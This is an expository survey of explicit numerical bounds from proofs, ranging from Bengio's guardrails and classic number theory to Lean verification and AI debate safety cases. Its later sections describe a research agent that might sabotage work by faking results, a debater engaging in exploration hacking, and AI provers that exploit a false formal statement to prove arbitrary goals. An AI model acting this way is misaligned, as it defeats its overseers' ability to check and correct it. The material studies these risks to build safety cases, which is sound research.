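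In one experiment, the imitator had to copy a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator answers yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrators. A client quits if they can tell that the recommendations come from the wrong probabilities. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps, around 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

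If all possible demonstrators had equal priors, the bound for this example would be about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The sum of the cubes over 32,768 steps can't be more than 32,768, so the bound is vacuous. Raising α to 2 × 10⁻⁸ would still keep the true demonstrator in the set with probability about 99 per cent, but would only lower the bound to about 3 × 10³¹.

### A guardrail for dependent data

Bengio and colleagues use the same idea in their second guardrail, which doesn't require independent data. Its guarantee holds from the start, but it contains the unknown prior weight of the true theory instead of the unknown number N of observations.

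Proposition 4.2 repeats step 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. Unlike with independent data, the posterior may stay low forever, because a rival theory may make the same predictions as the true one from some point on.

Proposition 4.3 bounds harm by taking the same largest product p(τ) × h(τ) as the first guardrail and dividing it by δ times the prior probability of the true theory. With 1,024 equally probable theories and δ = 0.01, this multiplies the product by 102,400, so the bound is often far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

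Propositions 4.4 and 4.5 use the imitator's rule for choosing which theories to consider. If α is below δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always among those chosen. In that case, the highest harm probability that any chosen theory gives is at least the true harm probability, at every step and in every context.

| System | Condition for a failure probability of at most δ | Unknown number |
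|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent | 1 − β ≤ δw | prior weight of μ_E |
| Imitator | α ≤ δw | prior weight of the true demonstrator |
| Guardrail for dependent data | α < δw | prior weight of the true theory |

A better proof could not remove w from Proposition 4.2. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which two theories disagree only about the first observation. The true theory assigns probability δ to one outcome, and the other theory assigns it probability 1. If that outcome occurs and the true theory's prior was small, its posterior falls to about δ times the prior and stays there, because the theories agree about all later observations. With a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the posterior is about 0.00001.

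### Living with an unknown weight

The most direct response is to assume a lower bound on w, for example by assuming that the true theory takes at most 1,000 bits to describe. Each bit by which the true description exceeds this limit doubles the bound on the failure probability. A bound of 1 per cent becomes 64 per cent after six extra bits, and after seven it exceeds 100 per cent and is vacuous. A safety margin is easy to add to the formula, but it makes the system more cautious. For the pessimistic agent, every two bits of margin double the number of early steps that it leaves to the mentor, if describing the number t takes 2 log₂ t bits.

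Someone who accepts the prior as a fair description of their own uncertainty can average over it instead. If the truth is theory i, with prior pᵢ, the guardrail loses it with probability at most the smaller of α/pᵢ and 1. Averaged over the prior, the failure probability is therefore at most the sum, over all theories, of the smaller of pᵢ and α. For K theories with equal priors, this is at most Kα. If the k-th theory has prior 2⁻ᵏ, then α = 2⁻¹¹ gives an average of at most about 0.6 per cent, even though the list is infinite. But a small average does not guarantee a small failure probability for every theory. If the truth is the thirtieth theory on the list, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

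Restricting the class of models can make w known. If the class is a list of K models with equal priors, each model has weight 1/K, and the only remaining assumption is that the true model is on the list. A shorter list gives a better bound but makes this assumption less plausible.

Plaut and colleagues restrict the problem in a way that avoids prior weights altogether. They assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a class of limited complexity, in a standard technical sense, and that lessons carry over between similar situations. If two situations are a distance r apart, then using the mentor's action from one in the other changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L · r. Their agent asks for help when it is too far from any relevant situation it has asked about before. Over T steps, both its total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps at which it asks shrink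 roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. They then show that such an agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor on average, even when some mistakes are irreversible and there are infinitely many situations. Two earlier results of this kind, by Maillard and colleagues and by Vanessa Kosoy, both required a finite number of situations.

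These rates replace w with a different unknown, L. The agent can run without knowing L, but calculating its risk requires a value for L. The rates are also slow when n is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the expression above falls to 0.01 after 10⁸ steps for n = 1 and after 10⁴⁴ steps for n = 10.

When no value of w is convincing, a user can at least measure how much the system's decisions depend on it. If the guardrail's harm estimate for an action stays the same when α is made a thousand times smaller, the decision would not change even if the assumed description length were wrong by about ten bits. If the estimate rises from 1 to 90 per cent, the decision depends almost entirely on the assumed value of w.

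The exploding bandit shows how such a test can mislead. The prior weight of the truth is known to be 1/1,024, so the guardrail is guaranteed to avoid underestimating harm with probability at least 1 − 1,024α. This bound is about 99 per cent for α = 10⁻⁵, but it guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes in which the agent chose arms at random and no guardrail intervened, and compared the estimates with the true harm probabilities. For larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated harm far more often than the guarantee required, but most of these overestimates were for the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that chance.

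## How large the bounds are, and how they are checked and reduced

The bounds so far range from 69 steps for CENTRY to a number with 370,000 digits for long-run averages. The size of an extracted bound depends mostly on how many times the proof repeats a step and whether each repetition starts from the result of the previous one.

### A scale of growth

The rate of metastability for the safety score applies a function about 1/ε times, starting from 0. After K applications, adding 100 each time gives 100K, and doubling and adding 1 gives 2ᴷ − 1. Raising 2 to the power of the previous result gives a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows with K. In each case, the result grows faster in K than the repeated function grows in its input.

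| Growth | Example | Value at n = 5 | Typical proof step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | n² | 25 | adding up losses that come out of a fixed total |
| Exponential | 2ⁿ | 32 | listing every pattern of length n and waiting for a repeat |
| Tower | n twos, each the exponent of the one before | 2^65,536 | repeating an exponential step n times |
| Iterated tower | the tower function applied n times, starting from 1 | a tower whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos | repeating a tower step n times |
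| Ackermann | the n-th function in the list that continues this way | larger still | induction that moves up one level at each step |

The *Ackermann function* eventually outgrows every function on the list, because it moves to a later function as n grows. The form of the induction in a proof indicates whether its bound can grow this fast. The logician Charles Parsons showed around 1970 that the bound stays below some fixed level of the list if every induction in an arithmetical proof is on a claim of the form "there is a number such that", where a computer can check the number. Induction on a claim of the form "for every r there is a W" has no such limit, because each step can use the whole function from r to W that the previous step produced.

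### Equally spaced numbers of one colour

Van der Waerden's theorem, from 1927, has a proof of the second kind. For any number of colours r and any length k, there is a W such that, however someone colours the numbers from 1 to W with r colours, some k equally spaced numbers have the same colour. For two colours and length 3, the original method gives W = 325:

1. Cut the numbers from 1 to 325 into 65 blocks of five. A block can have 2⁵ = 32 colour patterns, so two of the first 33 blocks have the same pattern. A third block lies as far beyond the second as the second lies beyond the first.
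2. Among the first three numbers of a block, two have the same colour, say red. The number equally far beyond the second of them is still in the block. If it is red too, we are done, so suppose it is blue.
3. Look at the same position in the third block. If it is blue, it completes three equally spaced blue numbers, one in each block. If it is red, it completes three equally spaced red numbers, the first red position in the first block and the second red position in the second.

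With two colours, the smallest W that works is 9. With three colours, the method needs blocks of blocks, with 3⁷ possible patterns for the smaller blocks and 3^30,625 for the larger ones. The resulting W has about 14,600 digits, although 27 is enough. Every further colour adds another exponential, so for length 3 the bound is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of colours, r. For length 4, the proof applies the length 3 result repeatedly, treating whole patterns as colours, so the bound becomes an iterated tower. Each further increase in the length k iterates the previous bound in the same way, so the bound grows like the Ackermann function.

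Girard's analysis of a later proof, which uses topology, led back to bounds of the same kind. Saharon Shelah found a different induction in 1988. It keeps the number of colours fixed while the length increases, and the bound stays at the level of the iterated tower for all k. In 2001 Timothy Gowers used Fourier analysis to prove

W ≤ 2^(2^(r^(2^(2^(k+9)))))

which has a fixed number of exponentials. Nobody can get below exponential growth, since Elwyn Berlekamp had proved in 1968 that for two colours and length p + 1, where p is prime, W must exceed p · 2ᵖ.

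A formula that grows more slowly is only guaranteed to give a smaller bound for large inputs. For two colours and progressions of length 3, Gowers's formula gives 2^(2^(2^(2^4,096))), while van der Waerden's method gives 325. Finding the smallest bound for a particular system therefore requires evaluating every known formula at that system's values.

### The first crossing of the prime count

Littlewood proved in 1914 that the number of primes up to x exceeds the estimate li(x) for some x, but his proof doesn't give such an x. Direct counting has not found one either. Revers (2025) reports in *New bounds in R.S. Lehman's estimates for the difference π(x) − li(x)* that the count stays below li(x) at least up to 10¹⁹.

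The proof has separate cases for whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false. The hypothesis is that the infinitely many zeros of the *zeta function* in a certain strip all lie on the strip's centre line. The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes the positions of the primes. Littlewood's student Stanley Skewes started with the case where the hypothesis is true, and proved in 1933 that the first crossing then comes before e^(e^(e^79)), or about 10^(10^(10^34)) according to *Fun With Very Large Numbers* (2011).

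The other case is harder to make explicit. A zero off the centre line causes swings large enough to produce crossings, but we can't say where they occur without knowing how far off the line the zero is. Skewes instead split the cases by whether any zero up to a certain height lies more than a certain small distance from the line. If none does, a version of the first argument still works. If one does, that distance gives a bound on where the first crossing occurs. In 1955, this gave him a bound of about 10^(10^(10^964)), with no unproved assumption.

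R. S. Lehman changed the method in 1966 by taking a weighted average of the suitably scaled difference between the count and li(x) over a short range of x. If the average is positive, the difference must be positive somewhere in the range. The average can be calculated from the zeros up to some height, with explicit limits on the error from ignoring the rest. Most of the later progress came from computing more zeros, up to the 525 million used in *A Still Sharper Region Where π(x) − li(x) Is Positive* (Saouter, Trudgian and Demichel, 2013).

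| Result | Crossing | Zeros used |
|---|---|---|
| Skewes, 1933 (assuming the hypothesis) | before 10^(10^(10^34)) | none |
| Skewes, 1955 | before 10^(10^(10^964)) | none |
| Lehman, 1966 | near 10^1,165 | 12,500 |
| te Riele, 1987 | near 6.7 × 10³⁷⁰ | 50,000 |
| Bays and Hudson, 2000 | near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶ | 1 million |
| Saouter and colleagues | the same crossing, located more precisely | 525 million |

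An earlier crossing may exist. Revers lists 13 candidates below 10³¹⁶, the most promising near 10¹⁷⁹ and 10¹⁹⁰, and expects them to be very difficult to rule out.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI had written in the language of the proof checker Lean. The next day the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Littlewood's second case therefore never arises. Skewes's 1933 bound now holds without any assumption, so his 1955 bound is no longer needed. Lehman's result had already made both obsolete sixty years earlier.

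A full proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not change the figure of 10³¹⁶, because Lehman's method needs the hypothesis only up to a certain height, which computers had already checked. A proof would remove one error term, but in the calculation by Saouter and colleagues that term was about 250 times smaller than the largest one. They also calculated that assuming the hypothesis shortens the interval containing the crossing to roughly a third of its length, an effect they call "modest".

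### Fixed points within a few hundred steps

Many algorithms search for a *fixed point* of a map T, a point that T leaves where it is. Suppose that T is *nonexpansive*, meaning that it never moves two points further apart, and that it has a fixed point p at a distance of at most d from the start. The *Krasnoselskii–Mann iteration* moves halfway from the current point x to T(x) at each step. In ordinary Euclidean space, a short calculation with squared distances gives

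(new distance to p)² ≤ (old distance to p)² − ¼ · (distance from x to T(x))²

The squared distances from x to T(x) therefore add up to at most 4d². These distances never increase, so after n steps the distance is at most 2d/√(n + 1). For d = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, 39,999 steps are enough. In 2007 the logician Laurenţiu Leuştean used proof mining to extract a rate of the same order, proportional to 1/ε², for a large class of curved spaces.

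The *Halpern iteration* does better by mixing the starting point back in with weight 1/(n + 1) at step n. Felix Lieder proved that the distance from x to T(x) is then at most 2d/(n + 1) in Euclidean space, so 199 steps suffice in the same example. Bravo and Contreras (2024) explain in *Stochastic Halpern Iteration in Normed Spaces and Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that no method that only combines the starting point with the values of T found so far can improve on the order of 1/n.

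For the linear maps behind the theorem about long-run averages, the Halpern iteration produces those averages. Applying T to an average of n + 1 terms replaces its first term with a new one at the end, so the average changes by at most 2‖f‖/(n + 1), where ‖f‖ is the norm of the averaged quantity. In the example with points moving round loops, 15 terms bring this change below 0.1. The 370,000-digit bound was for the same system and tolerance, but it concerned how much later averages differ from the current one. A user who only needs a point that T hardly moves therefore has a bound small enough to use.

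An algorithm needs more samples if it sees T(x) only with random errors of bounded variance. Bravo and Contreras give a method that needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ samples, apart from logarithmic factors, and prove that a wide range of methods needs at least on the order of 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, these bounds are ten billion and one million samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### How patient is patient enough?

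A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the current state and the action together determine its reward and the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* assigns an action to every state. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward n steps from now count γⁿ times as much as the same reward now, so a γ close to 1 describes a patient agent.

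In 1962 David Blackwell proved that if there are finitely many states and actions, a single policy is optimal for every discount factor γ between some threshold and 1. In 2023 Julien Grand-Clément and Marek Petrik derived an explicit bound on this threshold from the fact that distinct roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients can't be too close together. A simpler version of the idea also gives an explicit bound when there are S states, all probabilities are multiples of 1/m, and all rewards are integers between −R and R.

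1. The value of a policy solves S linear equations that contain γ. It is therefore one polynomial in γ divided by another.
2. Which of two policies is better from a given state depends on the sign of a single polynomial. Written in terms of x = 1 − γ and multiplied by a power of m, it has whole-number coefficients. Expanding the determinants that solve the equations shows that their absolute values add up to at most H = ⅔ · S · R · (3m)^(2S).
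3. Let the lowest power of x in this polynomial be xʲ. Its coefficient is a whole number other than 0, so this term has a size of at least xʲ. All the other terms together are at most H · xʲ⁺¹, which is smaller if x < 1/H. The sign therefore can't change between x = 0 and x = 1/H.
4. This holds for any two policies and any state. So a policy that is optimal for one γ above 1 − 1/H is optimal for all of them.

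With ten states, probabilities given as whole percentages, and rewards of 0, 1 or 2, H is about 5 × 10⁵⁰, so any γ above about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁵¹ is close enough to 1.

Much of this caution is unavoidable. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or try for a reward of 2 that requires eight successes in a row. Each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, and any failure sends the agent back to the beginning. This problem can be modelled with ten states. Getting eight successes in a row takes about 10¹⁶ steps on average, so trying is the better policy only if γ is above about 1 − 10⁻¹⁶. Each further success required adds one state and makes the average wait 100 times longer, so any general bound must grow exponentially with the number of states.

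Whether such a bound is useful depends on the algorithm. If the probabilities and rewards are known, a computer can work with a fraction of 51 digits exactly, and Grand-Clément and Petrik obtain algorithms that run in time polynomial in the length of the problem's description. The bound is much less useful for an algorithm that has to learn from samples. For a version of Q-learning, Bravo and Contreras give a bound proportional to 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁵), apart from logarithmic factors. For γ = 1 − 10⁻¹⁶, the factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ alone is 10⁸⁰.

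### One slip spoils the rest

A small arithmetic mistake in a proof can invalidate an explicit bound, while a theorem without numbers can still hold with a slightly different constant. When Revers rechecked a crossing near 10³¹⁶, the sum over the zeros came to 1.00292. Subtracting 1 and an error allowance of about 0.0028 left a positive average of only 0.0001, so a mistake of one part in 10,000 in the sum would have removed the evidence for the crossing.

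Mistakes also spread, since papers take their constants from earlier papers. IPAM, a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, has a project to address this by formalising such papers in Lean, called the *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network*. Terence Tao, who launched the project in 2025, describes the chain of results in his slides, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026). Limits on where the zeta function can have zeros give bounds for sums over primes. Those give bounds on the number of primes and the gaps between them, which lead to results in other parts of number theory.

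One application determines when the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n is *highly abundant*, meaning that its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number. This happens exactly when n is at most 70 or lies between 81 and 96, 125 and 148, or 169 and 172. Explicit bounds on primes rule out every n from 896,932 onwards, and a computer could check the rest. Lean has verified the theorem, assuming one published estimate. If correcting that estimate raised the threshold, the computer would have to check more cases.

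A bound that holds for every x may also be useless for most of them. Tao quotes a theorem by Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky about the sum of the logarithms of the primes up to x, which is approximately x. The relative error is at most

121.0961 · (ln x / R)^(3/2) · e^(−2√(ln x / R)), with R = 5.5666305

for all x ≥ 2. But this is above 100 per cent until x reaches about 10⁵⁴, so the same paper includes tables of better bounds for smaller x.

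The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes a large difference here. Saouter and colleagues quote a bound by Lowell Schoenfeld that used to depend on the hypothesis. From x = 2,657 onwards, li(x) differs from the number of primes up to x by less than √x · ln x/(8π). At x = e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³), the relative error in the prime count is less than one part in 10¹⁹, while the formula above would still allow an error of 192 per cent in its sum.

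Formalisation has already uncovered mistakes. Tao reports that most were minor, but a few required consulting the original authors, and some corrections slightly weakened the published bounds. Many tables were wrong in the last digit because of rounding. The project therefore multiplies each table's bounds by a safety margin, such as 1.01 or 1.02, so that a later correction to one table need not invalidate the results that depend on it. The margin increases slowly along the chain.

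The long-term aim is a "living spreadsheet" in which a better input automatically improves every result that depends on it. Tao's students are building AI tools for this. In May 2026, the tools took several hours to adapt an argument and worked well only when the inputs changed slightly.

### AI that improves a constant

Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement*, let AI agents search a proof for estimates that are weaker than necessary. They illustrate the method with Archimedes' approximation of π by polygons with 4, 8, 16, … sides. After n doublings the error is less than κ/4ⁿ for some constant κ. A proof that uses sin x > x − x³/4 and π < 4 gives κ = 1. Replacing the 4 in the first inequality with 6 lowers κ to ⅔, and the rest of the proof stays as it was. (If we also replace π < 4 with π < 3.15, κ falls to about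 0.33.)

Their main example concerns *Grothendieck's constant*, which measures how far the solution of a certain kind of hard optimisation problem can be from that of an easier approximation. In the 1970s Jean-Louis Krivine proved that the constant is at most 1.78221… and conjectured that this was its exact value. In 2011 Braverman and colleagues proved that it is smaller than Krivine's bound by some ε > 0, but didn't calculate ε.

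Li and colleagues first followed that proof with explicit numbers and got ε = 9.56 × 10⁻³³. Then they wrote out its structure in Lean as a chain of lemmas. One agent chose a lemma to improve, another rewrote its proof, and a third checked the result. The main gain came from lowering a constant that limits the error of a series from around 10¹⁵ to 2/7, which the agents did partly by replacing rough estimates with exact identities. This raised ε to 10⁻¹⁷. In a second example, from complex analysis, the agents raised the lower bound on *Korenblum's constant* from 0.3554 to 0.356565.

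The lemma structure was essential. In a comparison on the Grothendieck proof, the researchers reset the series constant to 1 and gave several versions of the system at least the same budget. The full system reduced the constant to 0.0000025, a simpler agent to 0.004, and independent single attempts to 0.071. Agents that had only the published bound, without the lemmas, made no progress.

New arguments have since improved on both results. The upper bound on Grothendieck's constant is now 1.7799, which improves on Krivine's value by more than 0.002 rather than 10⁻¹⁷, and a different method has raised the lower bound on Korenblum's constant to 0.4263. As with van der Waerden's theorem, tightening the steps of a proof can't make up for a poor overall approach, but it is an easy way to get a first number from a proof that has none.

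The structure of a proof also affects how much work extraction takes, because someone has to go through its lemmas. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib, Lean's main library, which is written by people. In Lean's internal form, 40 per cent of OpenAI's proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13 per cent of Mathlib's. OpenAI's proofs also achieved only 31 per cent of the reduction in length possible from proving every repeated piece once and reusing it, while Mathlib's achieved 73 per cent.

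Part of this gap comes from automated tactics, which generate long stretches of proof. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures were 55 and 86 per cent. Aryal measured the size of proofs, not the quality of their constants, so a needlessly long proof may still contain a good bound. But it is still worth removing the idle claims before extracting a bound from such a proof.

### What a machine check covers

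The check of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a thorough verification involves. According to the Lean community blog, volunteers confirmed that

- the statement in Mathlib is the Riemann hypothesis
- all 17 million lines compile
- the theorem proved is exactly that statement
- several independent programs accept the proof

The last point became more important during 2026, when AI models found bugs in Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks every proof, and in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how these discoveries led him to write a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness.

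A proof's assumptions also matter. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that Alpöge's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. By contrast, Li and colleagues add some numerical estimates as axioms, because Lean is slow at such calculations, and check them with separate software that tracks rounding errors. Doing everything in Lean can take a lot of computing time. In a post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a figure of more than 240,000 hours of processor time for a project that verified the Riemann hypothesis in Lean up to a height of 10⁸.

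The wording of a theorem can be wrong even when its proof is valid. Tao reports that when someone mistranslated a published result into Lean and made it false, AI systems often detected the error and used the false statement to prove whatever they had been asked to prove. People usually caught this because the proofs were suspiciously easy, but in a few cases they noticed only when difficult later results became easy too.

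An error that is harder to notice is applying a safety theorem to a system that doesn't meet its assumptions. If someone formalises the guardrail's threshold for a finite list of theories, Lean can confirm that the formula follows from the assumptions, but not that the observations are independent, that the true theory is on the list, or that the user has entered the right value for the largest overlap. In the exploding bandit the observations aren't independent, so the verified theorem wouldn't apply. Someone has to compare each assumption with the actual system, and for the guardrail that includes examining how it collects its data.

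## Applying the steps to two safety proposals: debate and Scientist AI

Safety proposals for real AI systems usually combine theorems with assumptions about training and deployment, and any theorem or assumption may not give an explicit number. Two current examples are debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and Scientist AI, which makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

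### Four claims about debate

A *safety case* sets out the claims and evidence that are meant to show that a system is safe for a particular use. At the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and starts afresh after a reset. In training, it debates another AI about whether its answers are correct, and a simulated human judge decides who wins the reward. The case rests on four claims:

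1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could earn much more by changing its policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a somewhat larger limit ε, because the debates and the training continue.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

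Buhl and colleagues call this type of argument an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that high performance in training implies approximate alignment. The limit here is perfect play, and the threshold is how close to it the debaters must come for their error rate to be at most ε′.

| Claim | Number needed | What the sketch offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | distance from equilibrium | signs that further training brings little improvement |
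| 2 | ε′ for a given distance from equilibrium | a proof still to come, for a suitable debate protocol |
| 3 | how far the error rate can drift between updates | regular retraining, but no formula for ε |
| 4 | how many bad actions sabotage takes | an estimate from threat modelling |

For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues treat every error as if a competent adversary had chosen it. They then compare the expected number of errors in a run with the number needed for sabotage. Suppose a run has 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 per cent, and sabotage takes 100 bad actions. The average run has ten errors, and if errors were independent, the chance of 100 in one run would be less than one in 10⁶². But an adversarial agent could keep the same average by making 100 errors in every tenth run and none in the others. So claim 4 needs a limit on the errors in each run, not just on the average rate.

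They also give a bound on the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system. It is of the order of

M · k · √T + M · ε′ · T

where M is the most that one decision can cost and k is the number of decisions between updates. With k = 100 and ε′ = 5 per cent, and ignoring constants, the second term is the larger one after 4 million decisions. Retraining more often shrinks only the first term, so in the long run the loss depends on ε′.

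The largest gap is in claim 1. Diminishing returns show that training has converged, but it may have converged on poor play. Buhl and colleagues worry most about *exploration hacking*, in which a debater avoids trying highly rewarded strategies so that training never reinforces them. The case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the debaters are not missing much reward. Nobody knows how to get one, though the sketch lists several ideas, such as training another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Buhl and colleagues call this a major gap and conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

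### How close to equilibrium is close enough?

The sketch was designed around a protocol called *prover-estimator debate*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this protocol that gives the number for claim 2 and shows how exact claim 1 has to be.

The protocol deals with *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. For example, a dishonest debater might claim that a large number is prime, split the smaller numbers into intervals, and say that no interval contains a factor. Both debaters can quickly test whether a factor exists, but finding the interval that contains it may be infeasible.

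In prover-estimator debate, a prover, Alice, gives an answer and supports it with q subclaims, and an estimator, Bob, assigns each subclaim a probability. Alice picks one where Bob's probability looks wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in the same way. After d levels, a human judges what is left. Alice earns rewards for correctly identifying Bob's errors, so an obfuscated argument gains her little. If she can't locate the flaw either, Bob can express mild doubt about every subclaim without giving her an error to point to.

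The theorem depends on a *stability parameter* ρ (unrelated to the overlap of two theories). If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most p, the main answer must be wrong with probability at most ρp. Suppose a claim is true if most of 12 studies support it, and eight do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If two of the eight, chosen at random, are wrong, each is wrong with probability ¼ and the majority is always overturned, so ρ = 4. If all 12 studies support the claim, ρ = 2. If an argument needs all 12 of its subclaims to be true, ρ = 12. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the current coauthors found and fixed the error.

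In the corrected theorem, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − ε′ of questions correctly if the debaters are within

α < ε′ / (5ρ^(d+1))

of an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. On all but an equally small fraction of questions, Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim and the argument must be stable.

With ρ = 4, five levels and ε′ = 5 per cent, α must be below about 2.4 in a million, on a scale where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. The tolerance is so small because an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/4,096 on this scale. Checking for diminishing returns is far too crude to confirm that training has reached this tolerance.

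The theorem is also explicit about computing power. Bob needs a circuit whose size is at most a constant times

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η², with η = ε′ / (5ρ^(d+1))

where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate of the circuit may consult Alice. For q = 12 and n = 1,000, this is about 3 × 10²⁷ gates, not counting the constant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, which is true in the sense that it grows polynomially when q is fixed. But every additional subclaim multiplies the bound by more than 8, and every additional level by more than ρ².

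The proof builds Bob's circuit by gradient descent, and its calculations limit the number of steps to 9 · 2^q · (2d + 1)²/η² per level, or about 7 × 10¹⁷ in the example. But nobody can run this procedure, because every step uses the true answers, which would take exponential computing power to obtain. The theorem therefore bounds the size of a good Bob but not how long training takes to find one, so Claim 1 still has no number.

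### What a newer protocol changes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but gives Bob a simpler task. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob calculates how sensitive the main answer is to errors in them, and Alice loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds ρ. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

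In the example with 12 studies, Bob picks one of the eight that Alice says support the claim. If the claim is false, at least two of those eight are wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least ¼. Over d levels, if Alice's answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever her strategy. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses. One can therefore repeat the debate and reject the answer if Alice loses even once.

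The table gives values for 12 subclaims and five levels. The tolerance and circuit size are for prover-estimator debate with ε′ = 5 per cent and 1,000-bit questions.

| Argument | ρ | Tolerance α | Size of Bob's circuit, up to a constant | New protocol: debates to catch a wrong answer with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| majority needed, all 12 agree | 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10²³ | 146 |
| majority needed, 8 of 12 agree | 4 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 4,714 |
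| all 12 needed | 12 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10³³ | about 1.1 million |

Li and colleagues also prove that this number of debates is close to the minimum. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and a method can query human judgement only as a black box, then being right 99 per cent of the time requires at least 0.98 · ρᵈ human judgements. For ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), the minimum is 1,004 judgements, compared with 4,714 for debate, at one judgement per debate.

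The new guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier theorem held only on average over questions. Bob's strategy is also now a fixed procedure, where previously his best strategy depended on Alice's. In the example, the procedure is to solve a linear programme with 12 unknowns. Ordinary software can do this, so Bob needs no training and cannot engage in exploration hacking.

This also gives a way to avoid relying on claim 1. If Alice is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, Alice must lose at least a fraction γ/ρᵈ of the debates. The error rate is therefore at most ρᵈ times the loss rate, which a developer can measure without knowing whether training has reached an equilibrium. If Alice lost none of about 94,000 debates on randomly chosen questions, the developer could be 99 per cent confident that the error rate is at most 5 per cent. Exploration hacking could still make Alice perform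 badly, but the losses would reveal it.

The calculation assumes that the human judge is always right. If the judge is wrong about a fraction s of the final questions, the same argument gives

error rate ≤ ρᵈ · (loss rate + s)

With ρᵈ = 1,024, a judge who is wrong about one final question in 1,000 already makes the bound vacuous. Bounding the error rate at 5 per cent would require the loss rate and the judge's error rate to add up to less than one in 20,000. This worst case is relevant because Alice chooses the subclaims and could steer towards questions that people get wrong.

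With the new protocol, the judge's error rate is therefore the most important missing number. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of their case, and say it is unclear how low systematic error must be. They suggest running trial debates and checking judges' answers against known ones in fields such as mathematics, though the results may not carry over to other fields. They also hope better protocols will let debaters block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Using fewer levels would also help, since with two levels and ρ = 4 the factor is 16 instead of 1,024.

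### Scientist AI in the limit

The guardrail theorems discussed earlier grew out of Bengio's idea of a cautious scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues give a safety argument for its central component, a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true. Training moves the predictor towards the Bayesian posterior P for a fixed dataset and never rewards it for the effects of its predictions on the world. A guardrail withholds a prediction if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by a set amount or more. (The log-odds of an event with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

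Let a(Q) be the amount by which deploying predictor Q behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of harm, according to P, compared with never answering. Q is *dangerous* if a(Q) exceeds a limit A that the designers choose. An appendix to the paper gives a limit result. If Qₜ is the predictor after t training steps and a(P) ≤ A, then

a(Qₜ) → a(P) ≤ A as t → ∞

The argument is that Qₜ approaches P, so the guarded version of Qₜ approaches the guarded version of P and inherits its safety.

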